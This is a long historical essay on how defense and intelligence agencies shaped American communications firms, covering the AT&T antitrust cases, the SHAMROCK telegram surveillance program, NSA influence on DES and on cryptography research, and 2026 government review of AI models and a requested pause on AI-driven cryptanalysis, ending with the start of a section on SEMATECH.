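On July 10, 1953, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell and urged him to drop the antitrust suit against AT&T. He told Brownell in a memorandum that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation." Almost thirty years later, a federal judge cited evidence that AT&T had prepared the July letter (Bolling 1983, *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust*). Bolling, an Army colonel who managed military communications, was largely sympathetic to the Pentagon's position.

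Brownell already wanted to get rid of the case. He asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury," and in June 1954 the company sent the department a list. The only major item was an offer to license its patents at reasonable royalties. In December 1955 the department told AT&T that it was ready to consider a decree along these lines, and the court entered one on January 24, 1956.

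The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents to almost any applicant without charge, which was more than it had offered. These patents made up 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. The free licenses did not extend to General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had exchange agreements with Bell. AT&T also had to license later patents at reasonable royalties. The decree barred it from any business other than telecommunications, except government work, so it could go on making missiles and running Sandia.

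Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory." The House Antitrust Subcommittee began investigating it the following year. Its *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1959) dismissed the decree as "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier. The subcommittee blamed Brownell's lack of will and the Defense Department's intense lobbying.

Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division when it negotiated the decree, defended the outcome. (Watzinger and colleagues mistakenly call him the presiding judge.) He argued that confining Bell to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and to end the exclusion of other suppliers. His claim about prices was reasonable, since regulators could limit what Bell charged its customers, but his claim about suppliers was not, because the operating companies continued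 to buy from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

It is hard to say how much the Pentagon's intervention mattered. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, had also told the Justice Department that it saw no need to separate Western Electric, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. Brownell might have settled anyway, but a warning from the secretary of defense gave him a much better public reason than AT&T's wishes would have.

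### What free patents did for other industries

Watzinger and colleagues studied whether other inventors used Bell's patents more once those patents were free. They counted citations, because a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They took 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They compared these with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year of publication, field of technology and number of earlier citations.

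From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups at nearly the same rate, but the rates then diverged. The averages in this table are derived from the study's estimates.

| | Citations per patent per year, 1949–1954 | Citations per patent per year, 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Both rates fell because inventors cite older patents less, but the rate for Bell's patents fell by 0.020 less. If it had fallen as much as the other group's, it would have dropped to 0.115, so the gain is 0.020 divided by 0.115, or about 17 percent. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, it amounts to about 940 additional citations over six years. The later period starts in 1955 because AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954, and the press was reporting on the negotiations by May 1955.

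Young, small companies and individual inventors benefited most. They cited Bell's patents 32 percent more than they otherwise would have, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Companies that already had exchange agreements with Bell did not cite its patents any more than before, which makes it less likely that the increase came from Bell's technology becoming more useful in those years.

None of the gain was in telecommunications, the industry the suit was about. About 42 percent of the patents were most likely to be used there, but a free patent was little help to a telephone manufacturer while Bell's own companies were the only large buyers. In other industries Bell did not control the customers, so a small company that got access to the technology could sell what it made.

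The finding that the gain came outside telecommunications is more secure than the exact percentage. An earlier version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the increase in citations at 7 percent. The abstract of the journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reports a lasting increase outside telecommunications but gives no percentage. *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of that version by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, dates the divergence to 1956 instead of 1955. It values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion, compared with $5.7 billion in the working paper. Both values are upper limits because they assume that nobody would have made the new inventions without Bell's patents.

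The Pentagon's success helped preserve Bell's monopoly in telephone equipment, and the government settled for a remedy that mostly helped other industries. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, said that the 1949 suit had allowed independent semiconductor companies to get started. He meant both the suit and the decree that settled it, and AT&T had already been licensing transistors freely while the case was pending.

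The decree also did some damage to competition by keeping AT&T out of computers. Kauper (2009), in *The AT&T Case*, calls the decree "profoundly anticompetitive" for that reason. He wonders whether the government would have sued IBM for monopoly in 1969 if AT&T had been free to compete with it. Kauper is not neutral, since he filed the second suit against AT&T as head of the Antitrust Division.

### The second suit and the Pentagon's objections

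By the late 1960s other companies had found ways to compete with Bell, but they needed its network. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach telephones that Western Electric had not made. AT&T then insisted on a protective device that only it supplied, and competitors complained that deliveries were slow. In 1969 the FCC allowed a small company called MCI to sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, carried by microwave radio. But a call on MCI's system still had to begin and end on Bell's local wires. FCC officials told Kauper that they found AT&T impossible to regulate.

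The Justice Department sued AT&T again on November 20, 1974. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and to separate Long Lines from some or all of the operating companies. Just before the trial, the two sides nearly agreed to a settlement in which AT&T would have given up three local companies and 40 percent of Western Electric. Judge Harold Greene opened the trial in January 1981, a few days before Ronald Reagan became president.

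Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to Attorney General William French Smith on February 21 that the military's control of its nuclear weapons depended heavily on AT&T's network, and that no other network in the country could do the job. He asked the Justice Department not to accept any breakup that would disrupt the parts of the network essential to defense. Weinberger soon told a Senate committee that he wanted the suit dismissed. On April 8 his deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, in writing to dismiss it.

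Baxter refused. He told reporters the next day that he took the Pentagon's position seriously but did not intend to "fold up my tent and go away." He also promised to litigate the case "to the eyeballs." Baxter was a conservative law professor who believed that a regulated monopoly had a special incentive to cheat. AT&T could move costs from its competitive businesses to its regulated ones, where regulators would let it recover them through higher telephone rates, and then undercut its competitors. He thought the way to remove that incentive was to separate the regulated businesses from the rest.

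The Pentagon set out its case in a study dated June 30, 1981. Bell planned, operated and repaired the network end to end, so it could reroute military calls quickly after an attack or a disaster. It also planned for such emergencies with the government. The Pentagon argued that separate companies would have much less reason to plan together, and that the government could not make up for this with contracts. It predicted "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect," because joint planning would eventually almost disappear.

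The Pentagon had some good reasons for concern. After a breakup, a military call might pass through several local companies and a long-distance carrier, with no single organization responsible for getting it through. But the staff wrote the study in a hurry, with help from AT&T and other companies. When AT&T's lawyers offered it as evidence, Greene criticized the Defense Department for working with the defendant. He later admitted the study because he concluded that it represented the department's traditional views.

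A cabinet task force that included Defense and Commerce, but not Justice, recommended that Reagan have the suit dismissed. He did not act on it. On September 11 Greene refused AT&T's own request to dismiss the case and wrote that the evidence so far showed that the Bell System had broken antitrust law in several ways. AT&T could still answer that evidence, but its executives now thought they would probably lose.

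### The 1982 settlement

Baxter and AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, announced a settlement on January 8, 1982. AT&T would give up its 22 local operating companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets. These became seven regional companies, which had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their customers. AT&T kept Long Lines, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could now enter the computer business.

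The settlement made a modest concession to the Pentagon. It allowed the local companies to share a central organization for engineering and other services, and required them to provide a "single point of contact" through which the government could coordinate them in emergencies and for national security. The Pentagon objected in April that nobody had said what money, staff or authority this office would have. The Justice Department devoted about a third of a page to national security in its 142-page response to public comments. It declined to discuss the Pentagon's objections in detail because the Defense Department was part of the government, which was the plaintiff.

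Greene took more interest in the Pentagon's questions about the office, which he called legitimate concerns. The Tunney Act of 1974 required him to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. He said he would look at the questions again when AT&T submitted its plan for the breakup, but he did not write answers into the decree. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) devotes one sentence to the point of contact and gives it no budget or power over the companies. The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984.

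### Whether the predicted harm came

Nobody can fully test the Pentagon's prediction, because the nuclear war for which it wanted a single network never happened. Even Bolling, who thought the breakup had weakened the network, suggested in 1983 that a competitive market might eventually give the military better communications than before. Joint planning also continued. In 1984 the government and the telephone companies opened a National Coordinating Center, where staff from competing carriers could plan for emergencies and restore service together.

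The Federal Judicial Center reports that civilian customers paid more for telephone service and were less satisfied with it in the years after the breakup. Kauper recalls that people were confused at first, but he thinks that over the following decade choice in long-distance service grew and inflation-adjusted prices fell. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since AT&T had used profits from long-distance calls to keep local service cheap.

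The evidence about research and manufacturing is better. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in fields where Bell had been active with patents in similar fields where it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent), an increase of 1,065 patents a year. Research spending in the industry also rose, which suggests that companies were not just filing more patents for the same amount of research.

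Bell's successor companies produced about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent, but the number of their most important patents did not fall. This matters because many people had feared the loss of Bell Labs as a national resource, although patents are an imperfect measure of the basic research for which Bell Labs was famous.

The local companies also began to buy equipment from suppliers other than Western Electric, whose share of their purchases dropped from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of American manufacturers of telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. This competition, which the 1956 decree had failed to produce, probably helped the military as a buyer of equipment, but these figures do not measure how well the divided network would have carried military calls in a crisis.

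The prediction of "lethal" long-term harm looks badly exaggerated, but serious short-term trouble is more plausible because the Pentagon had to find its own people to do coordination that AT&T had done for it.

### Why the Pentagon succeeded in 1956 and failed in 1982

In the 1950s Brownell wanted to end the case and could negotiate in private. He met AT&T's representatives at a West Virginia resort, according to Kauper, who relies on the journalist Steve Coll. Nobody had to defend the Pentagon's claims before a skeptical judge, and Congress examined them only after the decree was final.

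In 1981 the Pentagon had at least as much support within the government. Kauper believes that almost the whole cabinet, and most likely Reagan himself, wanted the suit dismissed. Yet the decision fell to Baxter. Kauper and Bolling both write that Smith had to stay out of the case, which Bolling attributes to past ties to AT&T. Kauper thinks Smith would otherwise probably have dismissed it. In the Federal Judicial Center's account, however, Smith backed Baxter because he resented other departments' interference. Reagan could still have ordered a dismissal, but his chief of staff, James Baker, feared the political consequences. Watergate had made people suspicious of presidents who interfered with the Justice Department, and Greene had already shown anger at the administration's meddling.

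The Pentagon had also lost credibility as an independent witness. Greene knew that AT&T had prepared Charles Wilson's letter in 1953 and had helped with the 1981 study. He wrote that the cooperation between AT&T and the two departments since the 1950s did not inspire confidence that they had acted only in the public interest. An agency that depends on a company may have to rely on it for technical facts that nobody else has, which makes it hard for a court to tell the agency's judgment from the company's.

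Technology had also changed. In 1956 most officials accepted that one regulated company should run the telephone network. By 1981 MCI was carrying long-distance calls and other manufacturers were selling telephones, so the Pentagon could no longer treat competition as impractical, though it could still argue that one network was more reliable.

AT&T's own choice probably mattered most. In the 1950s the company and the Pentagon both wanted to keep Western Electric within the Bell System. By late 1981 AT&T's executives wanted above all to keep Western Electric and enter the computer business, and they were willing to give up the less profitable local companies to do so. The Pentagon was still defending a single network, but AT&T had decided to break it up. The Pentagon's defeat was only partial, because Western Electric and Bell Labs, which did most of AT&T's weapons work, stayed together,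 and AT&T went on running Sandia.

### The national-champion argument since 2025

Commerce Department officials had another reason to oppose the second suit. They thought the United States needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan's growing telecommunications industry. This is the national-champion argument, that a government should tolerate a dominant company at home because it can compete with foreign ones. Since 2025, people have made this argument again, this time about competition with China.

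After a court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized internet search, the Justice Department sought to make it sell its web browser, Chrome. In March 2025 Google used a version of Bell's argument, urging the department to reconsider because a breakup would harm national security. The department still sought the sale, although it withdrew a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome in September, but he did so on other grounds, including the new competition Google faced from AI chatbots, so the security argument does not seem to have decided the case.

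The national security argument appears to have had more influence on a merger. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a competing maker of network equipment, for about $14 billion. The department settled in June, allowing the purchase with conditions. Officials defended the settlement partly as a way to strengthen an American competitor to China's Huawei. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department dismissed that summer, blamed the influence of lobbyists. The House subcommittee had complained similarly about the 1956 Bell settlement.

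Critics of the national-champion argument reply that competition strengthens a country's technology, and AT&T is one of their best examples. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) applies the results of the 1984 breakup to today's large technology companies. It notes that people also feared for Bell's research at the time, and that competitors quickly took advantage of the newly opened market. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar effect after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911: patenting in oil technology rose by about 15 percent relative to comparable fields.

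Bell and Standard Oil both controlled something their competitors could not do without. Bell owned the local telephone wires, and Standard Oil controlled the transport of oil. The precedent is therefore more relevant to a cloud company that sells computing power to competing AI developers than to a developer that leads only because its model is better. The Pentagon's old argument also applies less well to AI. In 1981 the Pentagon had no second national telephone network to buy service from, but it can now buy frontier models from several American companies.

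## Secret cooperation, wiretapping and control of cryptography research

AT&T and the Pentagon argued for a single telephone network in letters and hearings that the public could eventually read. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, secretly arranged to get the messages that communications companies carried. They also tried to limit what people outside the government could learn and publish about codes, because a professor's discovery could make foreign messages harder to read or American ones easier. In both cases officials usually began by asking, and the companies and researchers could have refused. The NSA took the same approach with AI companies in 2026, after their models found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

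### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave military officials access to every international message. The Army wanted to keep some of this access in peacetime. On August 18, 1945, it sent two men to New York to ask the three main telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal, and ITT refused at first. The Army's men then won over Western Union, went back to ITT and suggested that ITT would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT gave in and RCA agreed too, but the executives wanted the attorney general's personal assurance that the government would protect them from lawsuits.

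The NSA later took over the program, called SHAMROCK, and ran it until May 1975. RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international telegrams. Western Union, which took part until 1972, sorted its own traffic and supplied only certain foreign messages. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated in 1975, and its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* call SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception program that had ever affected Americans. In the program's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

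The program grew partly because the companies changed their equipment. At first they supplied microfilm and paper tape, and the government's analysts picked out the foreign messages by hand. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, which the NSA could copy and sort electronically. This also let the NSA find telegrams by Americans whose names were on "watch lists" from other agencies. By 1973 the FBI alone had more than 600 people and organizations on these lists, including opponents of the Vietnam War. The companies had understood in 1945 that the government would use only the messages of foreign targets, but they had no way to check this, and there is little sign that they tried.

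The NSA never got a warrant for the telegrams. Defense Secretary James Forrestal reassured the companies in 1947 and his successor did so in 1949, but neither could bind a later administration. The companies chose not to keep documents about the arrangement.

Church's committee learned of SHAMROCK in May 1975, from papers mentioning that the CIA had provided cover for copying telegrams in New York. The NSA at first said the subject was so sensitive that it would brief only two senators. It gave the committee details in September, after newspapers had published parts of the story. In November, Church read a report on the program into the public record over the agency's objections. The following March, as the committee's final report was about to go to press, the NSA announced that it had "discovered" another file on SHAMROCK, held by a lower-level employee.

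The companies escaped serious legal consequences. A Justice Department review in 1977 concluded that the program had broken wiretap laws, but it mostly blamed presidents and Congress for giving the agencies so much discretion. Antiwar protesters sued intelligence officials and the telegraph companies, but in 1978 an appeals court accepted the government's claim that the evidence was a state secret, and the protesters could not prove their case without it. That year Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court to approve much of the agencies' surveillance inside the United States.

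There is no good evidence that the telegraph companies made money from SHAMROCK. They probably cooperated out of patriotism and a wish to keep the government's goodwill, as AT&T did at Sandia. But they took a larger risk than AT&T did, because they were giving away their customers' secrets.

### The room in San Francisco and the immunity law

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some communications without going to the special court. In 2003 AT&T began operating Room 641A, a secure room in a telephone building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. Splitters divided the light in fiber-optic cables carrying internet traffic, so that one copy continued to its destination and an identical copy went to the room, where a machine could analyze it at high speed.

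Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, made the room public in 2006. J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the Federal Communications Commission, studied Klein's evidence and concluded that the equipment could monitor internet content on a massive scale, including purely domestic traffic. What the NSA collected is less certain. In 2019 a federal judge ruled that Klein could not establish the room's purpose from his own knowledge, because he had never helped run it.

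The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued AT&T in January 2006, and dozens of other lawsuits against telephone companies followed. In July a judge refused to dismiss the foundation's case on state-secrets grounds. The companies now faced the kind of trial that the telegraph companies had avoided.

In July 2008, Congress passed a law protecting companies that had helped with surveillance between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007. A court had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had helped after receiving a written request that described the surveillance as lawful and authorized by the president. The only exception was if the certification lacked substantial evidence. The companies did not have to show that the surveillance was legal. Courts then dismissed the case against AT&T, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

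Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had trusted the government in an emergency and would hesitate to help again if juries could punish them for it. This is reasonable, because a company usually cannot check classified claims about a threat. Opponents replied that companies with experienced lawyers should have insisted on a court order, and that lawsuits were one of the few ways to find out what the government had done. I think the opponents were right about the incentives, since a company that expects Congress to grant it immunity has less reason to ask for a warrant.

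Some companies refused to cooperate. The telephone company Qwest turned down the NSA's request for customer call records because the agency had no court order, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio. Nacchio later claimed that the agency had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. His claim calls for some caution because he made it while defending himself against insider trading charges, of which a jury convicted him.

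Yahoo challenged a surveillance order in the special court in 2007. Unlike the request Qwest had faced, the order was legally binding. Yahoo lost the following year, after the government had threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and it could not tell its users about the case.

Companies also received money for their help. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 included a budget of $278 million that year to pay companies for access to their networks. This was a small sum for companies the size of AT&T. Companies also learned from the leaks that they could lose foreign customers by cooperating, since those customers had no protection under American privacy law.

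### Secret inventions and a shorter key

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the patent office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if the agency decides that publication would harm national security. The act covers even privately funded inventions. An order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can ask for compensation but must show what the order cost them. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

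The NSA could also influence a product before anyone published it. In 1973 and 1974, the National Bureau of Standards asked for an encryption method that civilian agencies and businesses could use. IBM offered one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it because it had little expertise of its own. The method became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

DES uses a secret key to scramble data. Someone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Lucifer, an earlier IBM cipher, used a 128-bit key. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

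Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, thought the 56-bit DES key was far too short. In 1977 they described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and estimated that it would cost about $20 million. DES has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, so the machine could test them all in about 20 hours and would find the right one in half that time on average. The full search would have taken about 213 days with a 64-bit key and less than five minutes with a 48-bit key. Government officials replied that the machine would be much more expensive and take years to build, but a large intelligence agency could wait that long and spend much more than $20 million.

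Critics also distrusted the cipher's substitution tables, which replace one group of bits with another. IBM and the NSA would not explain how IBM had designed them, and some outsiders feared a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the tables, but had not tampered with the design.

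The committee appears to have been right about the tables. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by comparing how they encrypt pairs of slightly different messages. DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, explained in 1994 that IBM had known about the technique twenty years earlier, had designed the tables to withstand it, and had then kept quiet after discussions with the NSA.

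The critics were right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had helped to protect DES users against an attack that outsiders did not yet know, but had left them open to one that anyone with enough money could carry out. IBM got a national standard based on its own design, but for years it could not answer its critics because the answer was secret.

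### Warnings to academics and voluntary review

Universities were harder for the NSA to deal with than IBM. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was planning a conference where researchers would present papers on the subject. He warned that publishing such work might break arms export rules, which then covered encryption. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the NSA said it had not asked him to. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented papers on behalf of two of his students.

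In April 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications. One was for an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was for a telephone and radio scrambler that Carl Nicolai and a group of inventors in Seattle had developed with their own money. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within the year. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing their ideas would violate the First Amendment.

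The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to make his case in public. He argued that open research could expose weaknesses in American codes and teach foreign governments to improve theirs, which would make them harder to read. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included academics and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review:

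1. An author who was about to publish a paper on cryptography could send it to the NSA.
2. The agency would reply promptly and identify anything it wanted the author to change or leave out.
3. If they disagreed, the author could ask for advice from a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
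4. The author could publish the paper anyway.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought researchers should not accept even voluntary restraints, because the NSA had not shown that their work did any harm. Many other researchers sent in papers, and the NSA objected to few of them.

The review lost its purpose as the field grew. Cryptographers began holding annual conferences in 1981, and many of them were foreigners with no reason to consult an American agency. Some Americans sent their papers to the NSA and to colleagues at the same time, so the agency could no longer stop those papers from circulating.

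The government could do little to suppress cryptography research once other people had seen it, as two cases showed. In early 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order on an invention by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues. The three had already presented it at conferences, and the government withdrew the order within days. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Someone who had received a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

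### Early access to AI models

The government has since revived voluntary review, this time for AI models rather than cryptography papers. The executive order of June 2026 created a process for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order rejects any licensing requirement, and the Cairo Review describes the arrangement as "state access without formal state control." Officials test the model against classified benchmarks and promise to keep what they learn confidential.

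Officially, a developer can decline, as a cryptographer could in 1981, but in practice this may be difficult. AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access and regular consultation regardless of the order's wording. The government's temporary restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 that month gave them good reason to think so.

On December 6, VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models." He compared the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime and considered the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. He did not name the models or explain what "rejected" meant, so it is unclear whether officials gave orders or strong hints, and a developer might not see much difference between the two. The reviews of cryptography research in the 1980s at least had published rules, a committee for disputes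 and a clear right to go ahead.

The NSA also has its own interest in these models. The Cairo Review mentions reports in June that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. An agency that uses a model this way may prefer that others get it later, even if a prompt release would help defenders.

### The 2026 pause in cryptography research

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its work on code-breaking. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems that people were using.

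Later discoveries were more worrying. On December 2 the NSA, citing private disclosures by AI companies, called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that should withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies supported the call, but officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat." *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing messages in which even security experts could not tell how serious the problem was. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

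Reports soon followed that the NSA had asked companies to stop this research, though they disagree about which companies stopped:

- The New York Times reported on December 3 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. It had also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
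- VandeHei wrote that at least three companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The administration had asked for a pause, but he could not establish whether all of them had agreed.
- Reuters reported on December 6 that all three had paused. Its two anonymous sources said that Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). As Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, points out, nobody had reported Google's pause before.

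The companies have said less. In their joint statement of December 5 on the weaknesses in internet encryption, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had reported their discoveries to the government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they defended their testing of models for cryptographic skill before release.

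These accounts could all be true if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but kept testing what their models could do. Anthropic published research on November 30 about a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, but may have finished the work before the pause. The joint statement says this research was unrelated to the weaknesses reported to the government.

The NSA was considering going further, according to Reuters. It had shown the companies proposals to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at important findings, and limit how commercial users could use AI models to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not find out whether these would become formal rules, or who would enforce them. It said a clearance requirement could be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since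 the 1990s.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed and who should see the results. Reuters's sources said that the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers.

### Why companies are easier to pause than professors

To limit cryptography research in the late 1970s, the NSA had to persuade professors who worked independently at many universities and wanted to publish. In 2026 a few conversations with executives at AI companies could stop much of the leading research, because the companies owned the models and could tell their employees not to use them for code-breaking. In this respect the AI companies were more like IBM in the 1970s than like the professors.

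AI companies also had more to lose than the professors, who might worry about a grant or a patent. An AI company wants contracts and classified information about threats, and it now shows its unreleased models to the agency that asked for the pause. Even if the agency makes no threat, the company has reason to think about the next review. The Army used the same pressure on ITT, but the government can now also delay an AI company's main product.

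But an AI model is harder to contain than a paper. If an author withheld a paper in 1981, its results stayed largely with the author and a few colleagues. If a company withholds a result its model produced, any customer who asks the right questions could still use the model to find that result again, or to find others. That is why the NSA wants limits on commercial users as well as researchers. Such limits would not stop people from using a capable model whose developer had published its weights.

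The old legal powers do not fit the problem well either. The Invention Secrecy Act takes effect when someone applies for a patent, and a company can keep a mathematical discovery secret without applying for one. The government can classify information it owns or controls, but its power to classify a private company's mathematics is much less clear. Contracts could fill some of this gap if a company agreed to treat its findings as classified. The pause therefore depends mainly on the companies' consent, as SHAMROCK did.

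Clearances would also cause difficulty because AI companies employ many foreign experts. A Reuters source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Shamir's 1987 case was absurd for much the same reason, but he worked in Israel and could ignore an American order more easily than an employee in San Francisco can.

### Whether secrecy and a pause make people safer

The best argument for secrecy is that defenders need time. Replacing encryption means changing software and equipment throughout the economy. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses early, do not plan to finish replacing their own systems until the first half of 2027. If they had published the details in December 2026, attackers could have started work before most other organizations had made a plan. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so each month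 an attack stays secret may protect old messages.

Secrecy works only if nobody else makes the discovery in the meantime, and the history is mixed. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis quiet for about sixteen years. British government mathematicians secretly worked out a form of public-key cryptography in 1973, but researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same method in 1977. AI will probably shorten these periods. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within a few months, although it is unclear from their statement whether these were the same ones. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. We can't infer from a lag in general ability how long a particular discovery would take, but a lag that short gives little reason to expect another sixteen years of secrecy.

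A pause goes beyond secrecy because it stops companies from making discoveries. Its supporters can argue that this leaves nothing new to steal. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a company's internal disclosure rules don't protect that work from someone who breaks into its computers.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of companies. If Americans stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries may find them first, and defenders will not know what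 to repair. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without one have said similar things for decades.

The timing may also be a reason for more research. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world was already choosing and installing new encryption methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). Rejecting a weak method like HAWK before adoption is much easier than replacing it afterwards. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that such encryption depends on.

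Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the work anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. I find this a convincing argument against a long pause, but a weaker one against delaying publication of a specific attack by a few months. A short delay helps defenders even if a rival eventually catches up, whereas during a long pause defenders learn no more than anyone else.

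The proposed first look is harder to judge, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It might warn the makers of a vulnerable product at once, or use the weakness for a while before telling them. With the encryption standard DES, it strengthened the substitution tables but shortened the key, and outsiders took almost twenty years to learn why the tables were designed as they were.

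## SEMATECH and government rescue of the chip industry

The NSA asked AI companies to pause because it was worried that they were making progress too quickly. In the 1980s the Defense Department had the opposite worry, that American chipmakers were falling behind Japan's. It agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a consortium in which competing companies did research together. The American industry recovered, but it is still unclear how much SEMATECH contributed.

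### Why memory chips became a defense problem

In the early 1980s Japanese companies took over much of the world market for memory chips, the mass-produced chips that store a computer's data, because they were better at making them. A chip factory prints many chips on a silicon wafer and then tests which ones work. In 1986 about 75 percent passed in Japan and 60 percent in the United States, according to industry estimates in *Federal Research* (July 1992), a briefing by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programs for Congress. Japan had overtaken the United States as the largest chip producer in 1985, and Intel had stopped making the main type of memory chip.

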